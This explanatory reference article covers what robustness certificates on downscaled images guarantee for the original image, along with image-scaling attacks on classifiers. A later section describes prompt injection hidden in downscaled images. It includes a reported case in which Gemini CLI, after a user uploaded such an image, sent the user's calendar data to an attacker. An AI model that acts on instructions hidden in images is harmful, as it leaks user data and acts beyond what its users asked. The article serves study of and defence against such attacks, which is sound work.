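# What a robustness certificate on a downscaled image guarantees about the original image

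## Resizing as a matrix, and how a certificate is carried back through it

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". A small, carefully chosen change to the picture can flip the label even when a person notices nothing. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof, for a single picture, that no change within a stated set flips the label. The proof usually concerns the small array of numbers that the network receives. The picture that a camera takes, which a user or an attacker can edit, is often many times larger and is resized before it reaches the network.

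Resizing is close to a linear map because every output number is a weighted sum of input numbers, so we can use linear algebra to work out how much of the guarantee applies to the original image. This depends on the resizing method, how far the image shrinks and how one measures a change.

The *raw image* is the picture before resizing, with N values. The *resized tensor* is the downscaled array of n numbers that the network receives. The *scaling ratio* s is the raw width divided by the resized width. If the height shrinks by the same ratio, N = s²n. For example, a colour photograph 896 pixels square has 896 × 896 × 3 = 2,408,448 values. Resizing it to 224 pixels square (s = 4) leaves 150,528 values, one for every sixteen in the raw image.

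### Certified radius and the size of a change

The set in a certificate is usually a ball, meaning every change up to some size, in any direction. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) calls this size the certified radius. The label stays the same under any perturbation smaller than the certified radius, which varies from image to image. The *tensor radius* r is the radius of the ball certified around the resized tensor. The *raw radius* R is the radius of the largest ball around the raw image that the tensor certificate guarantees. Most of what follows explains how to get R from r.

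A classifier gives every label a score and returns the label with the highest. Suppose the scores can never move by more than L times the size of the input change (L is called a Lipschitz constant). For changes measured as ordinary distance, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius as the gap between the two highest scores, divided by L√2. With L = 1 and top scores of 2.9 and 1.5, the radius is 1.4 / 1.414, or about 0.99. Other methods compute a radius differently. Randomized smoothing, for example, uses a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The rule for carrying a radius back is the same for all of these methods.

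Brau and colleagues caution that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the certified ball. This matters a good deal when the image has been resized.

"Size" has three common definitions. Write d for a change, that is, a list of numbers to add to the values of an image.

- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of d: square the entries, add them up, take the root.
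- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L0 measure counts how many values (in some papers, how many pixels) change at all, by however much.

The three sizes can differ greatly for the same change. If values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.01 to each of the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour tensor gives an L-infinity size of 0.01, an L2 size of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.88, and an L0 size of 150,528. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in all three. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves its L0 size the same. The division rule derived below therefore fails for L0, and certificates that count pixels need a separate rule.

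Images are shrunk because many networks have a first layer and a final stage built for one input size, and because the computation needed grows with the number of pixels. The standard examples, given in *Adversarial Preprocessing* by Quiring, Klein and colleagues, are VGG19, which takes 224 × 224 pixels, and Inception V3 and V4, which take 299 × 299; ordinary photographs must be scaled before these networks can be applied to them. Resizing to a fixed size is less universal than it was. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) divides vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, into fixed-resolution pipelines that resize every input to the same square and dynamic-resolution pipelines that largely keep the picture's scale. But according to *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), even dynamic-resolution models such as Pixtral and the Qwen family automatically downsample or crop a picture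 that exceeds their limit on visual tokens, the units in which they process an image.

### Resizing as a weighted sum

Unroll the raw image into a single column x of N numbers and the resized tensor into a column y of n numbers. Resizing is then

y = Wx,

where the *resize matrix* W has n rows and N columns. Each row lists the weights with which the raw values enter one resized value. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, write resizing in this form, and Qu and colleagues treat the matrix as one more linear layer placed in front of the network. The description is very nearly exact. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, reconstructed the resizers inside several deployed vision-language models and found whole-number weights, which make the operation an exact linear map up to the final rounding.

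For the 896-pixel photograph W would have about 360 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Nobody needs to write it down, because the common libraries resize in one direction and then in the other. If X is one colour channel as an 896 × 896 grid, the resized grid is

Y = V X H,

with a vertical matrix V of size 224 × 896 and a horizontal matrix H of size 896 × 224. Quiring and colleagues use this factorisation, with other letters, to compute attacks. The weight in W that links a raw pixel to a resized pixel is the product of one entry of V and one entry of H. It follows that the largest factor by which W can stretch a change, in L2 or in L-infinity, is the product of the factors for the two one-dimensional steps. So one can study a single row of pixels and, if both directions use the same method, square the result.

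The weights themselves come from a *kernel*, a weighting function that the resizer centres on a sampling point in the raw image. Neighbouring resized pixels have sampling points s raw pixels apart. Everything then turns on how wide the kernel is. A *fixed-width kernel* covers the same few raw pixels whatever the scaling ratio. A *widened kernel* stretches in proportion to s, so that it covers every raw pixel, and image-processing people call this antialiasing. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and recorded the kernel widths, in raw pixels along one side:

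| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2s |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4s |
| Area | s | s | s |

"Bilinear" therefore refers to two quite different matrices, depending on the library. When the kernel is narrower than the spacing s, some raw pixels fall between kernels, and Quiring and colleagues bound the share of pixels that the resizer reads by (width / s)². At s = 4, this bound is a sixteenth for nearest neighbour and a quarter for fixed-width bilinear. Each unread pixel corresponds to a column of zeros in W, so it can be changed to any colour without altering the resized tensor.

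### Four pixels to two

In an example worked out for this reference, a row of four pixels is shrunk to two. If resizing copies pixels one and three, the rows of W are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). If it averages neighbouring pairs, the rows are (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). The raw row (80, 120, 40, 60) becomes (80, 40) by copying and (100, 50) by averaging.

Now change the raw row and follow the change through.

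| Raw change d | Wd, copying | Wd, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 0) | (5, 0) |
| (0, 10, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| (10, −10, 0, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |

Copying the first pixel preserves any change to it and discards any change to the second. Averaging the two pixels halves a change to either one and cancels equal and opposite changes. If every original pixel brightens by the same amount, both methods brighten every resized pixel by that amount.

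The *gain* of W is the largest factor by which resizing can multiply the norm of a perturbation. For copying, the squared L2 length of Wd is d₁² + d₃², which can equal the squared length of d but never exceed it, so the L2 gain is 1. For averaging, each pair contributes ((d₁ + d₂) / 2)² to the squared length. This is at most (d₁² + d₂²) / 2, with equality when d₁ = d₂, so the L2 gain is 1/√2, about 0.707. In L-infinity both gains are 1, consistent with the last line of the table.

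Standard formulas give both gains for a matrix W of any size. The L2 gain is the largest singular value of W, which is also how Brau and colleagues define the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer. The L-infinity gain is the largest total found by summing the absolute values of the entries in each row of W.

### The carry-back rule

Let f be the network and F the whole pipeline, so that F(x) = f(Wx). Suppose a certificate of radius r holds at y = Wx, meaning that f(y + e) = f(y) for every tensor change e with ‖e‖ ≤ r. Add a change d to the raw image. Because W is linear,

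F(x + d) = f(Wx + Wd) = f(y + Wd),

and the tensor moves by exactly Wd. The certificate applies whenever ‖Wd‖ ≤ r. So the tensor certificate covers this set of raw changes:

C = { d : ‖Wd‖ ≤ r }.

To find a ball inside C, write g for the gain. By definition ‖Wd‖ ≤ g‖d‖, so any d with ‖d‖ ≤ r/g satisfies ‖Wd‖ ≤ r and lies in C. That gives the carry-back rule:

R = r / g.

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, prove the same result in a more general setting. They certify an intermediate layer of a network and divide the radius by the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. A resizer is an easy case because its Lipschitz constant is known, whereas a trained network's is hard to compute.

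The rule assumes the same units on both sides. Pipelines often divide pixel values by 255 and rescale each colour channel before the network receives them, so the gain should include those factors too. Leaving out the division by 255 makes the answer wrong by a factor of 255. Zeng and colleagues point out that a constant factor of this sort can neither improve nor worsen a certificate, since it could equally be applied to the input beforehand.

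The set C is much larger than the ball inside it. W turns N numbers into n, so there are at least N − n independent directions in which changing the original image leaves the small image unchanged. For the 896-pixel photograph, that is 2,257,920 directions out of 2,408,448, or fifteen sixteenths. A change of any size along these directions stays within C, so C is unbounded. Together, these directions make up the null space of W. The null space makes enlarging images difficult because many large images lead to the same small one, so the lost detail has to be guessed. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) shrinks medical images by block averaging and uses prior information to estimate that detail.

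*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) projects each image onto a smaller number of directions and certifies it there. It describes the certified region in the original space as a "hypercylinder", a low-dimensional ball extended infinitely along the null space. The projection scales all the directions it keeps equally, so the cross-section is round. A resizer may shrink some of them more than others, and then the L2 cross-section is an ellipsoid whose half-axes are r divided by the singular values of W. The shortest half-axis is r/g, the same radius the carry-back rule gives. Because the cylinder has infinite volume, the paper measures only the part inside the cube of valid pixel values, which is sensible for photographs too.

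The two null spaces differ, though, because Pfrommer and colleagues choose their projection to discard features that contribute nothing to classification accuracy, while a resizer discards fine detail whether or not it matters. In the models that Cakiroglu and colleagues studied, adding any multiple of the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1 across four neighbouring columns before bicubic resizing at s = 2 leaves the resized tensor exactly the same. Twenty times the pattern changes some pixels by 60 grey levels out of 255. They used patterns of this kind to make pairs of images that have different correct answers, such as a diagram with three marks and the same diagram with two, but reach the model as bit-identical arrays. They found with their test that the construction was possible for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they screened, all of them at whole-number ratios.

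Any certificate that holds for one image of such a pair also holds for the other, with the same label and radius, and that label is wrong for at least one of them. The certificate does guarantee stability in the unbounded part of C, but whether that stability is desirable depends on whether the ignored detail changed what the picture shows.

### The best ball, and the network behind it

The ball of radius r/g is the largest that the certificate alone can guarantee. Let u be a raw change of size 1 that W stretches by the full gain, so that ‖Wu‖ = g. For any radius R′ larger than r/g, the change R′u has size R′ and moves the tensor by R′g, which is more than r. Consider a second network that agrees with f everywhere within distance r of y and returns some other label everywhere beyond. The certificate also holds for this network, yet its prediction changes under R′u, so the certificate alone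 cannot guarantee a ball of radius R′.

The actual network may be much more robust than this worst case, for three reasons. First, r is itself conservative, because Brau and colleagues describe a certificate as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Second, pixel values have a limited range, and the change that W stretches most may require a pixel brighter than white. The third reason is specific to resizing: the direction that the resizer passes most strongly may not be the one in which the network is fragile.

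A toy classifier that outputs which of two resized pixels is brighter shows this last effect. Its input is the raw row (100, 100, 90, 90). Its boundary is the line where the two resized values are equal, so we can compute exact distances instead of relying on a conservative certificate. Besides copying and averaging, we consider a triangular kernel widened to four pixels, the width Pillow uses for bilinear resizing at s = 2. After rescaling the weights at the edges so that they add up to one, the rows of W are (3, 3, 1, 0)/7 and (0, 1, 3, 3)/7. The singular values of W are 5/7 for changes that brighten both resized pixels together and √13/7, about 0.515, for changes that move them in opposite directions.

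| Resizer | Resized pair | r | L2 gain | R = r / gain | True raw distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | (100, 90) | 7.07 | 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Averaging | (100, 90) | 7.07 | 0.707 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Widened triangle | (98.6, 91.4) | 5.05 | 0.714 | 7.07 | 9.81 |

The carried-back radius is exact for copying and averaging, because each of those matrices has equal singular values and so favours no direction. For the widened triangle, it falls short of the exact radius by more than a quarter. The gain of 5/7 applies to overall brightening, but this classifier reacts only to contrast between the two pixels, which the overlapping kernels damp. Zeng and colleagues warn of the same looseness in encoders whose singular values vary a lot, and they build theirs so that all the singular values equal 1. Someone using a standard resizer can change the singular values only by switching to a different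 resizer.

A partial remedy is to certify the resizer and the network together, as Qu and colleagues suggest when they treat the resizer as part of the encoder. The analysis can then account for which directions matter to both. But this requires a new certificate, and someone who has only the number r can claim at most r/g.

### Two limits from a constant image

A uniformly grey image should stay the same grey when it is downscaled, so resizers make each row of W sum to one. This property alone bounds R from above for every such resizer, whatever its kernel. The short derivation is original to this reference.

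Let the raw change be +1 on every value. Its L2 norm is √N. The resized change is +1 on every one of n values, with L2 norm √n. The gain is the largest ratio that any change achieves, so it is at least the ratio for this one:

g ≥ √n / √N = √(n / (s²n)) = 1/s, and therefore R ≤ s · r.

In L-infinity the uniform change has size 1 before resizing and size 1 after, which gives

g ≥ 1, and therefore R ≤ r.

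Averaging over s × s blocks reaches the L2 limit, while copying, which has a gain of 1, stays a factor of s below it. For the same network and certificate, with r = 0.5 and s = 4, averaging gives a raw radius of 2 and copying gives 0.5.

A raw radius s times larger is less of a gain than it seems, because the raw image also has s² times as many values over which to spread the change. Dividing each radius by the square root of the number of values gives a typical change per value, and the limit becomes R/√N ≤ r/√n. The ball around the raw image therefore never allows a larger typical change per value than the ball around the tensor. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) raises the related concern that certifying a fixed L2 radius is less impressive for a 224-pixel image than for a 56-pixel one.

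In L-infinity, a certificate that allows every tensor value to move by two grey levels can never become a ball that allows three on the raw image, however large the photograph. If all the weights in W are zero or positive, the absolute values in each row also add up to one, so the gain is exactly 1 and R = r. If the kernel has negative weights, as bicubic does, the absolute values in a row add up to more than one, and R is smaller than r.

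Both ceilings limit what the certificate can guarantee, but the network's actual robustness can exceed them. In the toy example, a single row shrinks by a factor of 2, so the corresponding L2 limit is √2 times r. For the widened triangle this limit is 7.14, while the true distance was 9.81.

### The attacker's smallest change

So far the reasoning has run from a safe set of tensor changes to a safe set of raw ones. An attacker has the opposite problem. Suppose they know a tensor change e that flips the label and want the least conspicuous raw change that produces it. They need a d with Wd = e, and since W has a large null space there are infinitely many. The shortest in L2 is

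d = W⁺e,

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. When the rows of W are linearly independent, it equals Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹. *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution* (2024) states the fact for the benign task of enlarging a picture: the pseudo-inverse gives the minimum-norm solution, and one can add anything from the null space without disturbing the downscaled result. The reason is Pythagoras. Every solution is W⁺e plus some z with Wz = 0, the two parts are perpendicular, and so the squared length is ‖W⁺e‖² + ‖z‖². Any z other than zero only adds length.

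When the resizer copies pixels, the pseudo-inverse puts each number in e on the pixel that is copied and zero everywhere else, so the raw change is exactly as long as e. For block averaging, *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) gives the pseudo-inverse as a column of ones, which repeats each number across its whole block. The raw change is then s times as long as e in L2, and no larger in L-infinity. In the toy classifier, the attacker wants to bring both resized pixels to 95, where the label is about to flip. Under copying, the raw change (−5, 0, 5, 0) does this, with length 7.07. Averaging requires (−5, −5, 5, 5), with length 10, and the widened triangle requires roughly (−5.8, −3.8, 3.8, 5.8), with length 9.81. These lengths match the true distances in the table.

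Wang and colleagues also use W⁺ to split any image x into W⁺Wx, the part that the downscaler keeps, and x − W⁺Wx, the part that it discards. If the downscaler averages pairs of pixels, the row (80, 120, 40, 60) splits into (100, 100, 50, 50) and (−20, 20, −10, 10). An efficient attacker leaves the discarded part unchanged, since changing it would not affect the downscaled image.

The attacker does not have to form W⁺ for a full-size image, because applying the pseudo-inverses of V and H separately gives the same result. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) uses these two pseudo-inverses for a related purpose, to locate the raw pixels that a resizer's output depends on.

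The formula ignores the range of valid pixel values. Adding W⁺e may make a pixel darker than black, in which case the attacker needs a larger change, if a valid one exists at all. Quiring and colleagues account for this by posing the attack as an optimisation problem. They minimise the squared length of the raw change while keeping every pixel between 0 and 255 and requiring the resized result to match a chosen target within a small tolerance. Without the pixel limits and with zero tolerance, the pseudo-inverse gives the solution.

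Together with the carry-back rule, this gives lower and upper bounds on D, the L2 length of the smallest raw change that flips the label. The certificate gives D ≥ r/g. Any known tensor change e that flips the label gives D ≤ ‖W⁺e‖, provided that the altered image stays within the pixel range. If the singular values of W are all equal, ‖W⁺e‖ is ‖e‖/g, and the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is the same for the raw image as for the tensor. If they differ, ‖W⁺e‖ can be as large as ‖e‖ divided by the smallest singular value, so even a perfect tensor certificate can leave a wide gap between the bounds on D.

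## Nearest-neighbour sampling and the image-scaling attack

Nearest-neighbour sampling, the simplest way to shrink an image, copies the raw pixel closest to each resized pixel's sampling point and discards the rest. At a scaling ratio of s, it keeps one raw pixel in s², and those pixels determine the whole resized tensor. In an image-scaling attack, an attacker changes mainly those pixels, so that the image looks much the same at full size but becomes a different picture when downscaled.

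### Discovery and first tests

In *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) described the attack after examining how three popular neural-network frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, resize images. They explained it with a 4 × 4 image that shrinks to 2 × 2. Four of the sixteen pixels determine the result. The other twelve, which they called camouflaging regions, can have any values, so they can show most of a second picture.

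The main example in *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is a 672 × 224 pixel image of sheep. A sample program supplied with Caffe shrinks it to 224 × 224 and classifies it as a white wolf, with a score of 0.8890. The program also lists four other animals with lower scores. When Xiao, Chen and colleagues submitted the hidden wolf picture on its own, all five scores were the same to four decimal places.

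The match is exact because the long side of the picture shrinks by a factor of 3. Caffe resizes by bilinear interpolation, which normally blends neighbouring pixels. But Quiring and colleagues found that at odd whole-number ratios, the OpenCV library that Caffe uses centres its bilinear kernel on one pixel and gives the neighbours a weight of zero. The resizer therefore copied one line of pixels in three, as nearest-neighbour sampling would.

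The 2019 USENIX Security paper added an automatic method for making such pictures. Knowing the resizer and the network's input size, Xiao and colleagues turned the sheep into the wolf under nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in all three frameworks, although the 2017 preprint had suggested bicubic as a more robust choice. They had no working attack on area averaging or on Lanczos, which uses a wider kernel, but warned against treating either as safe. They counted an attack as successful if the image stayed within the numerical limits and fooled the program, whether or not a person would have noticed anything. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) gives a milder assessment, finding that only some of the popular platforms' preprocessing methods are vulnerable by default and that antialiasing removes the threat.

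Xiao and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, without knowing how any of them resized pictures. They inferred each service's scaling method and input size from its responses to 150 test images. They then cropped 935 photographs from 17 categories, none showing sheep or similar animals, to 800 × 600 pixels and altered each one so that it would shrink to the same picture of a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent returned "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every photograph. Azure returns several descriptive tags, and these included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the photographs. All four companies acknowledged the problem.

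These results show that the services received the wrong picture, but they are weaker evidence that a person would have been fooled. The inferred input sizes lay between 224 and 256 pixels, so the photographs shrank by factors of only 2.3 to 3.6. At those ratios, a fixed-width bilinear kernel can read about two fifths of the raw pixels and a bicubic one can read them all, so an attacker can leave few pixels unchanged. Some of the 935 photographs probably had visible traces of sheep. As of August 2020, according to TU Braunschweig (2020), nobody had reported a real attack.

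### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the raw image that a person should see, and t the small picture that the network should receive. The attacker looks for the smallest raw change d that turns one into the other. In the notation used here, the problem that Xiao and colleagues pose in 2019 is to

minimise ‖d‖₂ subject to ‖W(x + d) − t‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + d ≤ 255.

Here ε is the tolerance for matching the target. Xiao and colleagues set it to 1% of the pixel range, or 2.55 grey levels. In a weaker form of the attack, the attacker specifies only t and makes the raw image as different from t as possible, whatever it depicts.

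For a general resizer, finding the attack image means solving a large quadratic program. Because libraries resize in one direction and then the other, Xiao and colleagues could split the program into a small problem for each column, followed by one for each row, with a slight loss of precision.

Nearest-neighbour sampling needs no solver. Write y = Wx for the honest resized tensor. With ε = 0, the pseudo-inverse already gives the cheapest change: tᵢ − yᵢ at the raw value copied into position i, and zero everywhere else. The new value tᵢ comes from a valid picture, so it lies between 0 and 255 and the pixel limits never get in the way. A solution exists for every pair of pictures, and its length is

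‖d‖₂ = ‖t − y‖₂.

The attacker must change the original image by exactly the distance between the two small images. Allowing a tolerance of 2.55 levels reduces each change by at most 2.55 levels, which is little when the typical change is 100 levels.

Wider kernels make the problem harder, because a single raw value may affect several resized ones. Xiao and colleagues point out that a white source and a black target may have no workable solution, and that where one exists, a viewer may notice dark dots on the white. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Quiring, Müller and Rieck drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures, and attacked several resizers. They kept the pairs for which the attacked image still resembled the source and shrank to the target, which left at least 585 pairs for every combination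 of library and method they tried.

### Why a gain of 1 gives so little protection

Copying pixels, as in the four-pixel example, has a gain of exactly 1 in both L2 and L-infinity, so R = r and resizing never makes a change larger in either norm. This seems to contradict the attack, in which a change that people overlook at full size replaces the whole picture after downscaling.

The two facts fit together because length is a total, and the raw image has s² times as many values over which to spread it. A better guide to what a viewer notices is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. Since the attacker changes only sampled values, ‖d‖ = ‖Wd‖, and

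RMS of d = ‖d‖ / √N = ‖Wd‖ / (s√n) = (RMS of Wd) / s.

So the RMS change per raw value is s times smaller than the RMS change per resized value. Suppose the attacker moves every sampled value by 100 grey levels. With s = 4 and a resized tensor of 224 × 224 × 3, this alters 150,528 of the 2,408,448 raw values. The mean squared change is

150,528 × 100² / 2,408,448 = 625,

and its square root is 25 levels. At s = 8 the same tensor change gives a mean square of 156.25 and an RMS of 12.5.

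Image-processing researchers usually report the mean squared error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measured in decibels (dB). For 8-bit images it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error),

and a higher number means a closer match. For s = 4 it comes to 10 log₁₀(65,025 / 625) = 20.2 dB, and for s = 8 to 26.2 dB. Each doubling of s adds about 6 dB, although the network receives the same replacement picture every time.

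| Scaling ratio s | Share of pixels read | RMS raw change (levels) | PSNR (dB) | Shift in block average (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 100 | 8.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 50 | 14.2 | 25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 25 | 20.2 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 1/64 | 12.5 | 26.2 | 1.56 |

In their 2020 study, Quiring and colleagues treat a PSNR above 25 dB as a strong match and count an attack as failed below 15 dB. If each sampled value changes by 100 levels, the PSNR reaches 15 dB at a scaling ratio of about 2.2 and 25 dB at about 7. They also showed attack images to 36 people, who missed most of those that targeted OpenCV or TensorFlow at ratios above 5.

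PSNR is only a rough measure of how visible changes are, because it ignores where they are. Noise of 25 levels on every pixel has the same PSNR as isolated specks of 100 levels on one pixel in sixteen. The last column of the table considers a viewer far enough away for each s × s block to blur into one spot. If all the specks are brighter than their surroundings, the spot brightens by only 100/s² levels, which is about 6 levels at s = 4 and less than 2 at s = 8. Up close, the specks may be easy to see on a white wall and hard to find in foliage.

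### Why the tensor certificate still holds

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 100 levels is 100/255 = 0.392. If every value of a 224 × 224 × 3 tensor changes by that much, the L2 size of the tensor change is

0.392 × √150,528 = 0.392 × 388 = 152.

The greatest possible distance between two such tensors is 388, when one is all black and the other all white. A certificate with r = 0.5, the example used earlier, covers changes up to about 1/300 the size of the attacker's.

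A larger certificate would not help, because an attack that changes the label always falls outside a valid one. Suppose the network labels y "sheep", with a certified radius r, and labels t "wolf". If t were within r of y, the certificate would be false. So the attacker has to move the tensor by more than r, and since the gain is 1, the raw change must also be longer than r. The attack therefore falls outside both the ball around the tensor and the ball of radius R = r around the raw image. The same holds in L-infinity, where a speck of 100 levels in the raw image changes the tensor by 100 levels. If the certificate allows eight levels per value, that change is outside both balls.

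An image can look unchanged and still lie far outside the certified radius. For the 896-pixel photograph, a raw change that keeps the PSNR at 25 dB or better, the mark for a strong match, can have an RMS of up to 14.3 levels. Over 2,408,448 values, that is an L2 size of 87, while the certified raw radius is 0.5. Even a much stricter limit of 40 dB permits a size of 15.5. The certified share of such changes shrinks as the photograph grows. For a photograph twice as wide, with s = 8, the two allowances double to 175 and 31, while the raw radius under nearest-neighbour sampling remains 0.5.

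The tensor certificate also covers enormous changes, so long as they miss the sampled pixels. Consider the finished attack image at s = 4, a sheep photograph in which one pixel in sixteen belongs to a wolf. Suppose that the full-size sheep photograph and a full-size version of the wolf picture differ by 100 levels at every value. Someone could arrive at the attack image from either of them:

| Starting picture | Values changed | L2 size of raw change | L2 size of tensor change |
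|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep photograph | 1/16 | 152 | 152 |
| Wolf picture | 15/16 | 589 | 0 |

The first change replaces the tensor that the network receives. The second is almost four times as long but doesn't affect the tensor, so the wolf's certificate covers it completely. If the operator runs the certification procedure on the attack image, it returns "wolf" with the wolf's radius. That result is valid for the tensor, but a person looking at the raw image sees a sheep and would consider the certified label wrong.

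Making the network more robust cannot prevent scaling attacks. Quiring and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper that these attacks would succeed even if neural networks resisted all adversarial examples, because the resizer outputs a perfect picture of the target class. The network labels that picture correctly. Gao and colleagues likewise distinguish the model's weakness to small perturbations from a weakness in the scaling algorithm that allows downscaling to turn one picture into another.

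### Hidden instructions in multimodal systems

A scaling attack on a classifier can only make its label wrong. Multimodal assistants read text in images and may act on it, which exposes them to prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show such text when a system downscales them.

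Trail of Bits, a security firm, first tried this on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The firm had connected it to the automation service Zapier, using a default configuration that approves the assistant's actions without asking the user. After the user uploaded the picture, the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The theft depended on both the hidden text and the automatic approval. The firm also demonstrated scaling attacks on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark.

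These demonstrations did not include success rates, but they show that the mismatch between raw image and resized tensor occurs in ordinary products. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the downscaled one, so even a careful user would not have seen the model's input. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of downscaling them or, if images are downscaled, showing users what the model receives.

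In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with a method that adjusts the image in response to the model's answers. They report 87 successes in 100 trials with one search method and 91 with another, although their abstract gives 84.5%. They tested only this model, on 20 images.

Zeeshan and Satti's results are hard to interpret as a scaling attack for two reasons. First, the success rate was nearly the same under nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic downsampling, at 86% to 92%. An attack aimed at the pixels that one resizer uses should depend on the resizer, so the search may have found more general disturbances of the picture. Second, they call the changes imperceptible, but their average distances of 0.085 and 0.069 (RMS changes on the 0-to-1 scale) correspond to PSNRs of about 21 and 23 dB, both below the 25 dB that Quiring and colleagues take as a strong match.

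A larger study shows that the attack's success depends heavily on the scaling ratio. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 300 test images of 512 × 512 pixels, each with an instruction worked into a busy texture such as leaves or woven cloth. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. They counted an attack as successful if the model failed to report the instruction at full size but reported it after downscaling.

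| Downscaled side (pixels) | Scaling ratio | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues did the downscaling themselves and describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test, not as the resolution every deployed model uses. The criterion also concerns model outputs at full size and does not show that people would overlook the text.

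Zhao and colleagues placed the pictures on web pages and sent two agents, programs that browse and click on a user's behalf, to use them. The agents noticed the hidden instruction more often than with baseline images, with the rate rising from 37% to 68% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 13% to 30% for GPT-4o. Harmful actions remained rare, rising from 2.33% to 4.00% for Gemini-3-Flash (7 to 12 of 300 cases) and from 1.67% to 3.67% for GPT-4o (5 to 11 of 300). These small counts are weak evidence for an effect on behaviour.

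The pictures also work differently from the sheep and the wolf. In a separate test on 100 images, area resampling, which averages away isolated pixels, lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%. This is probably because the hidden text lies in the coarse pattern of light and dark, which any reasonable resizer preserves, while the fine texture that obscures it at full size disappears. In a nearest-neighbour attack, the hidden picture occupies a sparse grid of pixels and survives only if the resizer copies those pixels and ignores their neighbours. A detector that compares a picture with nine smaller versions of itself did better than area resampling. On another split of 70 attack images, it cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 clean pictures.

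## Area averaging under randomized smoothing

Averaging each s × s block of raw pixels dilutes the scattered pixel changes used in a nearest-neighbour attack. It also reaches the L2 limit noted earlier, so a certified radius r on the downscaled image guarantees a radius R = s · r on the original. Randomized smoothing gives an especially direct proof of this radius because its certificates depend on random noise, which the resizer averages along with the image.

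### How smoothing produces a radius

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, not to a single run of f.

Suppose f returns the winning label on noisy copies with probability p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 size below

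r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 because a normal variable falls less than two standard deviations above its mean 97.7% of the time. In practice, all the remaining probability is assigned to one rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula shortens to r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof considers the most fragile base classifier with the given p_A. With two labels and a particular perturbation δ, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Moving the input by δ lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof depends on f only through its vote shares, so f can be a network of any size.

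Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. For example, if σ = 0.25 and 97,900 of the 100,000 copies get that label, the lower bound is about 0.9776 and the radius is about 0.50. Even if all 100,000 did, the bound would be only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

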